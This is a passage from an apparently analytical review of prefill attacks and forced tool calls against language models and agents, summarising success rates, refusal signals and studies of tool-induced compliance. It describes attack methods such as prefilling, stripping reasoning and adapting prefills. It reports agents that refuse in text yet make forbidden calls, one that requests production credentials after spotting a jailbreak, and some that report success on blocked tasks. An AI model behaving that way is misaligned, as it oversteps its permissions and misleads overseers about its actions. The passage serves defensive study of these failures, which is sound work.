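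At the start of the prefill, harmfulness scores were nearly identical in successful and failed attacks, while refusal scores already differed. This suggests that the outcome depended more on the strength of the model's tendency to refuse than on whether it detected the harm. But the evidence is correlational, and because the attacks use different requests, some may be easier to refuse for reasons these scores don't capture. The free-generation column is especially hard to interpret because a model that is writing an apology will score high on apology words, so the signal may be partly a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

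The same paper's defence, J-Anchor, provides some causal evidence by pushing the refusal signal back up. On Llama-3.1, with one set of harmful requests, this cut attack success from 65.2% to 1.0%, while pushes in random directions cut it only to 49.5%. But on Gemma 4, even random pushes cut it from 82.7% to 0.3%, which resembles the disturbance effect in Kwon's controls. A return to refusal therefore doesn't always show that the push targeted the right signal.

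The strength of the harmfulness signal depends heavily on where researchers measure it. Before the successful prefills began, the signal was 3.80 at the marker that names the assistant's role, well above any value in the table. The drop from 3.80 to 1.55 isn't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues used separate harmless averages for that marker and for response tokens. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the same conclusion with experiments that inserted the assistant-role marker again partway through a response and read the hidden state there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at the inserted marker as the response went on, while the ordinary generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. A monitor that reads only the latest word could therefore miss information that the model still holds.

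It is less clear whether stronger recognition of harm protects a model. Kwon tried a weaker prefill, and the model refused 41 requests and fulfilled 29. In random pairs of one refused and one fulfilled request, the refused one had the higher harm score about 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, which is only modestly better than chance. In the attacks on Llama-3.1, however, successful attacks had a higher average harmfulness score at the role marker (3.80) than failed ones (3.38).

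### The chance of recovery

A model that has begun a harmful answer can still stop. Let h be the chance that it returns to refusal at a given token, if it hasn't done so already. The chance that it carries on past that token is 1 − h, and the chance that it carries on past n tokens in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance of recovery within n tokens is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Small differences in h add up over a long answer. These values of h are illustrative and don't come from any model:

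| Chance per token (h) | Within 10 tokens | Within 50 tokens | Within 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 64% | 98% |

Two models whose chances of breaking off into a refusal at each token are h = 0.001 and h = 0.02 are hard to tell apart from a single token, because both nearly always continue. Over 200 tokens, the first usually completes the harmful answer and the second almost never does.

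The chance of turning back at each token, h, varies by position, so the chance that a model turns back within n tokens is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). Neither Kwon nor Yang and colleagues measured these values, but their results suggest that h is highest early on and then falls. If so, a model that hasn't turned back within the first dozen or so tokens is less likely to do so later than a constant h would imply.

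Recovery rates also vary between requests. Suppose half of all harmful requests have h = 0.001 and the other half have h = 0.02. Over 200 tokens, the model recovers on about 58% of them, but the formula gives 88% if you use the average rate of 0.0105. A developer who estimates one overall rate will therefore tend to overstate how often the model recovers, and most of the failures will be on requests with low h.

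The model may also recover too late. With h = 0.02, it has an even chance of stopping within about 35 tokens. In a long set of instructions, it might reveal only a sentence or two by then, but a tool call is often much shorter. In the earlier deleted-backup example, if the attacker fixes the call up to the tool's name, the model has 15 tokens left to recover. Its chance of doing so is 26% at h = 0.02 and 1.5% at h = 0.001.

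A model may still represent the harm after it has stopped refusing, which is useful to defenders. Training can try to connect that representation to refusal at later positions, which would raise h. Other software can also read the representation from the model's hidden states and stop or redirect the output. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is an option for whoever runs the model but not for a customer who sees only the API's replies. A prefill cannot affect a classifier that reads only the request.

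Being able to read the signal is not yet enough to detect harmful requests reliably. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests phrased like its training examples, but only 0.49 to harmful requests from another collection. Adding a second source of harmful examples to its training raised that score to 0.89, but the probe then flagged 64% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 12%.

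## How often models continue a harmful opening

Published attack success rates for prefills run from under 1% to 100%. Near the bottom, the security company Trend Micro measured 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini in a test that counted every attempt separately. Near the top, Li and colleagues reported a rate of 99.82%. They tested six models on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and repeatedly rewrote their prefills to make them succeed more often. Some models resist prefills better than others, but the studies also differ in how many tries they allow, which requests they use and how they judge the replies. In some tests, the server may never have continued the prefill.

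### Open-weight models

The broadest evidence comes from Struppek and colleagues, who tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two other models judged the replies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored how much each reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and scores of 4 or more counted as harmful. Qwen3Guard classified each reply as harmful or not. In the main results, an attack counted as successful only if both judges rated the same reply harmful. Neither judge saw the prefill, so the scores reflect only what the model added.

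These are the results for five of the larger models, as shares of requests with at least one success. The last three are reasoning models, and their prefill went at the start of the reasoning.

| Model | No prefill, 115 tries | Best kind of prefill, 5 tries | All kinds of prefill, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct (235B) | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
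| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

The top row is the clearest evidence that prefills cause the harm. The model complied with 173 of 179 requests when given prefills, but only 1 without them, even with 115 tries at each request. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest final rate, 99.4%, but prefills account for much less of it because the model complied with most requests without prefills when asked often enough.

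The middle column slightly overstates an attacker's likely success, because the researchers picked the best of 23 kinds of prefill after seeing the results. An attacker choosing in advance would sometimes choose badly. Across six large models, the best kind succeeded on an average of 73.7% of requests, while a short, all-purpose agreement to help succeeded on only 19.6%. Some kinds worked well on one model and poorly on another. A developer who tests only the most obvious opening could therefore underestimate the risk.

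Larger models were generally no safer. In most families the rates were similar at every size, and in one family of reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the rate over all prefills rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. But using either judge alone, the rate was at least 92% for all three sizes in that family, so the rise may reflect how often the judges agreed more than a difference between the models.

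People who run open-weight models can download a copy with the refusals edited out instead of using prefills. Struppek and colleagues tested edited copies of three models, with five tries per request and no prefill. The edited copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking complied with 78.2% of requests, that of Qwen3-Next Instruct with 91.6% and that of GPT-OSS-120B with 98.3%. The full set of prefills achieved roughly the same rates on the original models.

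The quality of the harmful answers differed more. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rated the prefilled model's answer better 86.9% of the time. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the edited copy's answer better, 85.8% of the time for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. Fixing the prefill weakness in those two models would therefore hinder a determined attacker fairly little while edited copies are available.

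### Models behind an API

Kien Do, a software developer at Trend Micro, found much lower rates in *Sockpuppeting* (2026), which tested models through commercial services and on the company's own servers. The test used 14 kinds of prefill to try to make models write malicious code or reveal their system prompts. The article says it covers eleven models, but its results table lists ten, seven of which accepted a prefill. Each rate is a share of the 420 attempts made on that model.

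| Model | Where it ran | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |

The other three models, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, each scored 0% because the service rejected the request before it reached the model. These scores are good evidence that the block works, but they don't measure whether the models would continue a harmful opening. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 99.4% when Struppek and colleagues ran it themselves.

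The low rates for the other models are harder to interpret because Qwen3-32B's results differ widely between the two studies. At 3.3% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, but Struppek and colleagues report 81.6% in five tries with the best kind of prefill. The number of tries explains only a small part of this gap. Choosing the best prefill explains some of the rest, and differences in the requests and judges may too.

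Some servers may also have failed to continue the prefill. Do points out that self-hosting programs such as vLLM accept a final assistant message without checking it. But by default, vLLM closes that message instead of continuing it, and the article doesn't mention checking for this. It says that Azure accepts prefills but that the models there may "backtrack". If the server closed the prefill, the model would also appear to backtrack. The 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini could therefore reflect good safety training, a prefill that never took effect, or both.

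Other details make the rates hard to rely on. The article reports 420 attempts per model, but 14 kinds of prefill, two aims and 30 prompts per aim would make 840. It doesn't explain what counted as success, and some of its examples are mild. In one, the model writes a one-line script that displays a message, the textbook demonstration of a common website flaw. In another, it reveals a generic system prompt along with settings that don't exist.

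The article also recommends instruction tuning as a defence, because Qwen3-32B was nearly five times as vulnerable as Qwen3-30B-Instruct (14 successes versus 3). It describes the 32B model as a base model, but Struppek and colleagues list it as instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't show what instruction tuning does.

### Success per attempt and per request

An attacker can usually try again, so even a low success rate per attempt can give a high chance of at least one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate per attempt. This is the same formula used earlier for recovery. The highest rate in Do's test was 15.7% per attempt, which is low compared with the figures for open-weight models. At that rate, one attempt for each of the 14 kinds of prefill gives a chance of 1 − 0.843¹⁴, or about 91%. The table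 applies the formula to four of the rates above, for 5, 14 and 115 attempts.

| Rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 14 attempts | 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 7% | 44% |
| 3.3% | 15% | 37% | 98% |
| 8.3% | 35% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 15.7% | 57% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Even GPT-4o-mini's 0.5% would become 44% in a study that allowed 115 tries.

The share of requests that succeed at least once in 14 tries is probably below 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the model always refuses half of the requests and complies with the other half 31.4% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is still 15.7%, but at least one of the 14 tries would succeed for about 50% of requests. At the most extreme, if the 420 attempts were 14 tries at each of 30 requests, all 66 successes could have come from five of the requests,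 or 17%.

Differences between prefills have the opposite effect, making the formula underestimate how many requests succeed. If one of the 14 prefills always worked and the others never did, the rate per attempt would be 7%. The formula would then predict that 65% of requests succeed, when all of them would. Do found that a few kinds of prefill produced most of the successes, so this effect is probably present too. The article doesn't report successes by request, so the formula's estimate can't be checked.

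In Anthropic's published results for prompt injection, the formula badly overestimates how many scenarios an attacker breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an automated attacker that had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would break essentially every scenario, but the attacker broke 23 of the 40. Against Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 8 scenarios, compared with the formula's prediction of about 24.

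The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added further safeguards to Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise could easily be due to chance. Still, someone who saw only one of the counts could conclude that the safeguards helped or that they hurt, depending on which count it was.

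### Different requests and different judges

With no prefill, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 83.2% of the ClearHarm requests within 115 tries. It complied with 21.7% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests on a wider range of subjects, including disinformation, hate, illegal goods and sexual content. The order reverses for the largest Qwen3-2507 Thinking model, which complied with 1.7% on ClearHarm and 15.0% on StrongREJECT. Each developer has presumably trained harder on some subjects than on others, so a rate from one set may not hold for another.

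Prefills narrow these differences. Across all kinds of prefill, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 99.4% of ClearHarm requests and 90.1% of StrongREJECT requests. The Qwen model complied with 84.4% and 86.3%, respectively. Both sets consist mostly of general questions that take little reasoning to answer. Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on specialised technical requests too, but didn't test any.

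The judge can matter as much as the model. Struppek and colleagues report separate results for each judge, based on the same replies:

| Test | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Both on the same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no prefill, 115 tries | 7.8% | 46.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, best kind of prefill, 5 tries | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, all kinds of prefill, 115 tries | 95.5% | 100% | 75.4% |

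The combined figure can be 32.4% even though each judge alone gives more than 87%, because the combined rule requires both judges to count the same reply as harmful. Suppose a request gets five replies, and one judge counts only the second as harmful while the other counts only the fourth. Each judge alone records a success for that request, but the combined rule records a failure. The best kind of prefill may also differ from one column to the next. This doesn't affect the last row, which covers all the prefills, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

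The judges probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Qwen3Guard might label a vague discussion of a weapon harmful, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard might score it below 4 out of 5 because it is too unhelpful. Requiring both to agree is a sensible way to avoid overstating how often an attack works, though it can also miss real successes. Struppek and colleagues read some of the replies and found a small number of errors in both directions. They didn't check whether the harmful instructions were correct, so the rates measure how often models comply and only indirectly measure the danger.

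### When the model reasons first

A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to notice that a request is harmful. In the tests by Struppek and colleagues, the two most resistant models in the first table both reason first. GPT-OSS-120B resisted best when the prefill was in its reasoning. It usually then briefly explained why the request wasn't allowed and refused.

Other models behaved less safely. When attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models succeeded, nearly all the harmful material was typically in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning tended to contain organised instructions or runnable code. A judge that read only the final answer would have scored many of them as refusals. That might be fair for a hosted model whose provider hides the reasoning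 from the attacker, but a person running an open-weight model sees all of it.

The same counting rule probably explains why reasoning sometimes made models look worse even without an attack. With no prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83.2% of requests within 115 tries when it reasoned and to 14.0% when the researchers made it skip reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 65.9% and 8.9%. Much of these models' apparent failure to refuse may be harmful detail in their reasoning about how to respond.

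Prefill attacks had similar overall success rates whether or not these models reasoned. Attacks that prefilled Qwen3-32B's reasoning succeeded on 97.8% of requests, and attacks that skipped the reasoning and prefilled the answer succeeded on 96.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 99.4% and 93.9%. Replies were often less detailed when the model skipped its reasoning. Newer Qwen models mostly reasoned even when the researchers tried to prevent it.

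When the researchers left GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning empty and prefilled the answer instead, the share of requests with at least one success rose from 25.1% to at least 99%. This model's resistance therefore depends on a reasoning step that anyone who controls the token sequence can remove.

Removing that step makes the model less capable. On a set of maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B normally got 96.2% right, and combining empty reasoning with most kinds of prefill lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. This loss of capability offers little protection against requests that mainly need factual knowledge, such as those in ClearHarm. It might matter more for an attack that requires planning or difficult code.

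An attacker can also keep the reasoning and adapt the prefill to the model. Struppek and colleagues wrote one for GPT-OSS-120B without much effort, and it succeeded on 92.2% of requests. Its harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens, against 1,754 for the general prefills, and the model's score on maths problems fell by only 4.8 points. A prefill adapted to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short after the prefill raised it to 83.8%. Reasoning clearly helps against general-purpose prefills, but a test that uses only those will overestimate how well the model resists an attacker who has studied it.

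### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Anthropic tests its models for prefill susceptibility before release. It describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Fable 5 has the same parameters with extra safeguards, so it shares the underlying weakness. In a limited evaluation with those safeguards on, Fable 5 was generally less vulnerable to misuse than Anthropic's recent public models.

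The comparison comes from an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model uses one of about 1,450 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions to probe the tested model, and it can write turns as if it were that model. Another model, Mythos Preview, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of measures, including prefill susceptibility if the investigator used a prefill. Mythos 5 scored as about equally susceptible to prefills as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6.

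These scores are averages that combine how often a model misbehaved with how badly, so they aren't attack success rates and can't go on the same scale as the other studies' figures. They also measure the effect of a slightly different technique, in which the investigator inserted complete harmful turns into the conversation and the model then began a turn of its own. Anthropic distinguishes this from leaving the final turn unfinished for the model to continue, which it calls the more powerful technique.

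Mythos 5 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to continue inserted text in which it appeared to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the same in its own tests. Anthropic considers this behavior neither entirely new nor actively dangerous. Fable 5's API rejects an unfinished final turn, but callers can still supply earlier turns that the model never wrote, so they can still exploit the weakness that the audit measured.

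## Refusal when the output is a tool call

The attack success rates so far measure how often models write harmful prose. A chatbot can refuse by withholding harmful text, but an agent must also withhold the harmful tool call, because an executor will run the call even if the response includes an apology.

### What a forced tool call removes

A forced tool call prevents the model from answering in text, so the model can refuse only through the tool it picks or the arguments it writes.

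The model also can't reason before the call, because Anthropic's API doesn't allow thinking when a tool call is forced. Some models depend heavily on that reasoning, as GPT-OSS-120B did in tests by Struppek and colleagues.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) found that reasoning can help agents refuse too. The benchmark has 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, which agents carry out with mock tools. The researchers told three models to reason before acting and to describe the calls they planned. Refusals rose from 48.9% to 61.7% of tasks for GPT-4o, from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1.1% to 10.6% for Mistral Large 2. Telling the models simply to think step by step changed the rates by less than three percentage points. Reasoning about the planned action may therefore matter more than reasoning in general, though the study tried only one wording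 of each instruction. The benefit disappeared when the researchers added a standard jailbreak to the tasks.

A strict schema removes most of the remaining places where the model could refuse. Anthropic suggests combining `any` with strict mode to guarantee that the model calls a tool and that the arguments fit the schema. The model can then refuse only in free-text arguments, such as the path in the backup example. "I won't delete this" is a valid string there, and the executor would look for a file of that name and find nothing.

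### Recovery within 30 tokens

Under the recovery formula, a model with h = 0.02 has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of turning back within a 30-token call and a 98% chance within 200 tokens. To reach 98% within 30 tokens, it would need an h of about 0.12, six times as high.

Even 45% is probably too high for a strict schema. Where the grammar allows only one token, such as a brace or a field name, the model can't recover, so h is zero. If the schema dictates 20 of the 30 tokens, the model has only ten chances to recover, and its overall chance of recovery falls to 18%.

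A model can still prevent a harmful action after it has started writing the tool call, provided the executor waits for a complete call. If the model spoils the call at token 29, the executor does nothing, whereas a prose answer that breaks off at token 150 has already given the reader 149 tokens. Longer tasks also give the model more opportunities to stop. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that recovery matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a harmful task usually needs a series of calls. This helps little when a single call does the damage, as in the backup example.

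### What forcing did to the models of 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their tasks with and without forced tool calls on nine models. A harm score gives partial credit for each part of a malicious task that the agent completes, and a separate judge decides whether the agent refused. These are the results for six of the models on the public test set:

| Model | Refusals, free choice | Refusals, forced call | Harm score, free choice | Harm score, forced call |
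|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 40.5% | 48.4% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 63.3% | 11.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 63.1% | 20.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 84.5% | 14.4% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 80.3% | 13.5% | 26.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 82.2% | 80.9% |

Forcing had little effect on Mistral Large 2, which hardly ever refused even without it. Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate barely changed, but its harm score doubled. Its average score on runs that the judge marked as refusals rose from about 4% to about 20%, as calculated from the study's average for runs without a refusal. Most likely, Opus made the forced call, earned partial credit for it, and refused as soon as it could write text again. On a second, private set of tasks, Opus refused more often with a forced call (77.3% against 66.7%) but still had a higher harm score (25.8%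 against 15.8%).

A refusal rate can therefore miss most of the effect of forcing. The harm score may overstate that effect, because many of these tasks start with a web search, and an agent that searches and then refuses has done little damage.

In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether forcing six models of the time to call a function would make them write harmful text in its arguments. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, and a version of GPT-4 judged the results. With one try per request, the attack succeeded on 58% to 98% of requests, depending on the model. With up to five tries, the range was 86% to 100%.

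They then changed one condition at a time. In one test they switched tool choice to `auto` and left everything else alone. In another they put the same text into an ordinary chat message. The figures are shares of requests:

| Model | Forced call | `auto` | Same text in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

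The first two columns differ only in the tool-choice setting, so they are the best available evidence that forcing a call weakens safety. Forcing was only part of the problem, because two of the models still produced harmful arguments for about a third of requests when they were free to decline. The chat column is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues wrote the text for a tool call, and that alone may have made it less persuasive in a chat.

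Gemini's safety filter stopped none of the requests when the harmful text was in a tool call's argument, though it stopped about a third when Wu and colleagues tried two other attacks.

All these models are old, and Anthropic's newest ones, including Fable 5.2, reject forced tool calls. This means they can always answer in text, but that makes them safer only if they still refuse harmful requests when they have tools.

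### Tools lower refusal even when nothing is forced

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this with a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received the same 250 requests both as a chatbot and as an agent with a transfer tool. The requests came from ordinary users who wanted to make a payment, and included complications such as an arithmetic problem or an emergency.

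Llama never gave rule-breaking advice as a chatbot. As an agent, it attempted or made a prohibited transfer in 63% of runs with no complication and in 12% to 85% of runs with one, depending on the complication. Mistral's range as an agent was 0% to 76%. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models as chatbots, but the results show that Mistral gave rule-breaking advice for up to 18% of some kinds of request.

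This is a small study of two older models and one task. It also compares a chatbot's advice with an agent's actions, since a chatbot without tools can't transfer money. One of its main conclusions, that guardrails blocked half of Llama's attempted violations, looks doubtful. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of one group of runs but completed them in only 41%. However, the completed violations came from a version of the simulation that blocked nothing. Only half of the tool runs used that version, so the gap may simply come from counting its violations as a share of all the runs.

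Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps between chatbot and agent. They gave AgentHarm tasks to eight open-weight models under several conditions. In one, the model had no tools. In another, the prompt listed the tools for the task but told the model to reply in prose. In the last, the prompt told the model to carry out the request with the tools. Nothing in the API forced a call. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

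| Model | No tools | Tools listed, told to reply in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models from the first condition to the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Listing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of each model's drop. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but listed no tools had no consistent effect. Refusal rates in conversation also poorly predicted refusal rates with tools. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B are almost equal in the first column but 68 points apart in the last.

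Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' hidden states still carried a harmfulness signal just before the first output token. A readout built from ordinary conversations could also separate harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at the same level of this signal, the models refused less often when they had tools, especially when the signal indicated only mild harm. Kwon and Yang and colleagues found much the same with prefills.

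Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. The researchers took requests that a model refused both with tools and in conversation, then ran an automated search for text that would overturn each refusal. With the same search budget in both settings, they broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in conversation. For the two Gemma models, they broke only 20% and 25% of refusals with tools, and again none in conversation.

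Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to deployed agents. The researchers switched off reasoning where they could, but many current agents reason before every call. They also measured compliance differently for conversation and tool calls. A judge model read the conversational replies, while a program checked whether the agent called the functions each task needs, which can include an ordinary web search. If one such call is enough to count as compliance, an agent that searches and then decides not to continue would count as complying.

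Models that work with images show a similar drop in refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found more failures to refuse with tools than without them on three benchmarks. One suggested cause is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image before the model's final response restored some of the lost refusals, and a developer who builds the message list could do this fairly easily.

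### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model refuses in text but still makes the forbidden tool call. They tested six models in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had mock tools that returned private data. It also had seven harmful scenarios, two of them plain requests and five based on known jailbreaks. The researchers ran every scenario with each of three system prompts: a neutral one, one that added safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use. They used fixed rules rather than a judge model to decide whether a call was forbidden.

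The first three columns of figures show the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call. The last column shows the share in which the model made a forbidden call but then refused in its final text.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Refused in text but called, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
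| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

With the safety prompt, 219 runs, or about 5%, combined a refusal with a forbidden call. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt. It refused in text in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). A monitor that reads only the final message would have passed all of these runs as safe.

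Claude's lead comes mostly from runs in which it called no tool, which made up 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. Counting only runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11% to 24% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira take this to mean that Claude avoids tools rather than following the rules better. That seems too harsh, because making no call is a proper refusal in a harmful scenario, and leaving those runs out removes the cases where the model got it right. Their explanation fits DeepSeek better. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt came with a general fall in tool use, and it was the model most likely to make forbidden calls in harmless control scenarios, at 14.2% of runs.

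A thinking budget of 4,096 tokens didn't prevent these failures. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four production credentials on the grounds that the access controls would determine whether access was allowed. A keyword classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in this category, though nobody checked the classifier against human ratings.

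The 219 cases may not all show a model refusing and acting at once, because GAP scores the final message, which comes after the tools have returned their data. A model might fetch a record and then refuse to share it because of what it contains. That is a different failure, though still a breach if the query itself was forbidden.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) removes most of this doubt, at least for small models. Seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each had a single tool, which fetched a web page. Each of the 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page, and the models could choose whether to call the tool. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also refused in the same turn, before seeing the page, so the page's contents can't have caused the refusal.

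The models fetched the page less often when the request was harmful, doing so for 7.8% to 89.9% of harmful requests and 95% to 100% of requests to summarise the same page. Three commercial models fetched it for 21–44% of harmful requests and 93–99% of summary requests. The requested operation affected the fetch rate more than the topic did. On 147 requests, replacing the harmful operation with a neutral one raised the average fetch rate by 19 percentage points, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8. A filter that screens for dangerous topics would therefore rely on the weaker of the two signals.

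Declining the call didn't always prevent harm either. Mistral-7B had the lowest fetch rate, 7.8%, but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of requests, drawing mostly on its training. Fetching a public page is also harmless by itself, so writing a refusal but still requesting a page is much less serious than writing one but still deleting data. The study didn't test tools that change anything.

### What warnings and blocks change

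In GAP, the safety prompt increased the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 points for every model. Warnings helped the retrieval agents less. Nawal and colleagues tested a safety warning in the system prompt, a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, and both together. These cut harmful fetches by 14.2 points on average, but with both in place the models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests. Either kind of warning helps only where a developer controls the prompt, because a caller on an open API can leave it out.

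Training a model to refuse in text sometimes also reduces its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, each on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. In three models, harmful fetches fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9% of harmless calls. The other four lost too much ordinary tool use for a fair comparison. Two of them stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and one produced repeated tool-call tokens. These are pilot results because the study used only one training recipe and one run per model.

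Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls and redacted private data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, it reduced the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed private data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It didn't measurably reduce the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. The paper concludes that enforcement catches forbidden calls but doesn't deter models from attempting them.

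The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the experiment's design almost guarantees the second. A model learned about the enforcement only when the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. A test of deterrence would have to measure what the model does after its first denial. The paper has only preliminary observations on this. Some models stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported success on tasks that the software had blocked.

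### Fixing the tool name or the first argument

No published experiment seems to fix the first argument tokens of a harmful tool call and measure how often the model completes it. Wu and colleagues come closest. They fixed which tool the model had to call, but the model wrote the whole argument. The model also wrote the arguments for the forced calls in AgentHarm.

Experiments with prose prefills by Qi and colleagues and by Kwon both suggest that the first ten or so tokens matter most, and a tool name and the start of one argument could easily fill that window. Models with tools also refuse less to begin with, and they have fewer tokens left in which to recover. Together, these findings suggest that fixing part of the argument would weaken refusal further.

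A rate measured on prose prefills can't simply be applied to tool calls. A prose prefill usually commits the model to helping, whereas a `delete_file` call opens the same way whether the deletion is harmless or harmful, because the harm depends on the path. A model might therefore be less likely to comply after a fixed tool name than after a sentence of agreement. It can also make a call fail by writing one wrong character in a file name, which has no real equivalent in prose.

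The experiment would be straightforward on an open-weight model. A tester could fix the first 1, 8 or 18 tokens of the backup call, as in the earlier example, and pair each harmful call with a harmless one that has the same structure, such as deleting a temporary file. The tester should score each call by what the executor would have done, and should count broken arguments separately from refusals so that a model that is bad at writing file paths doesn't look safe.

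### A way to decline inside the schema

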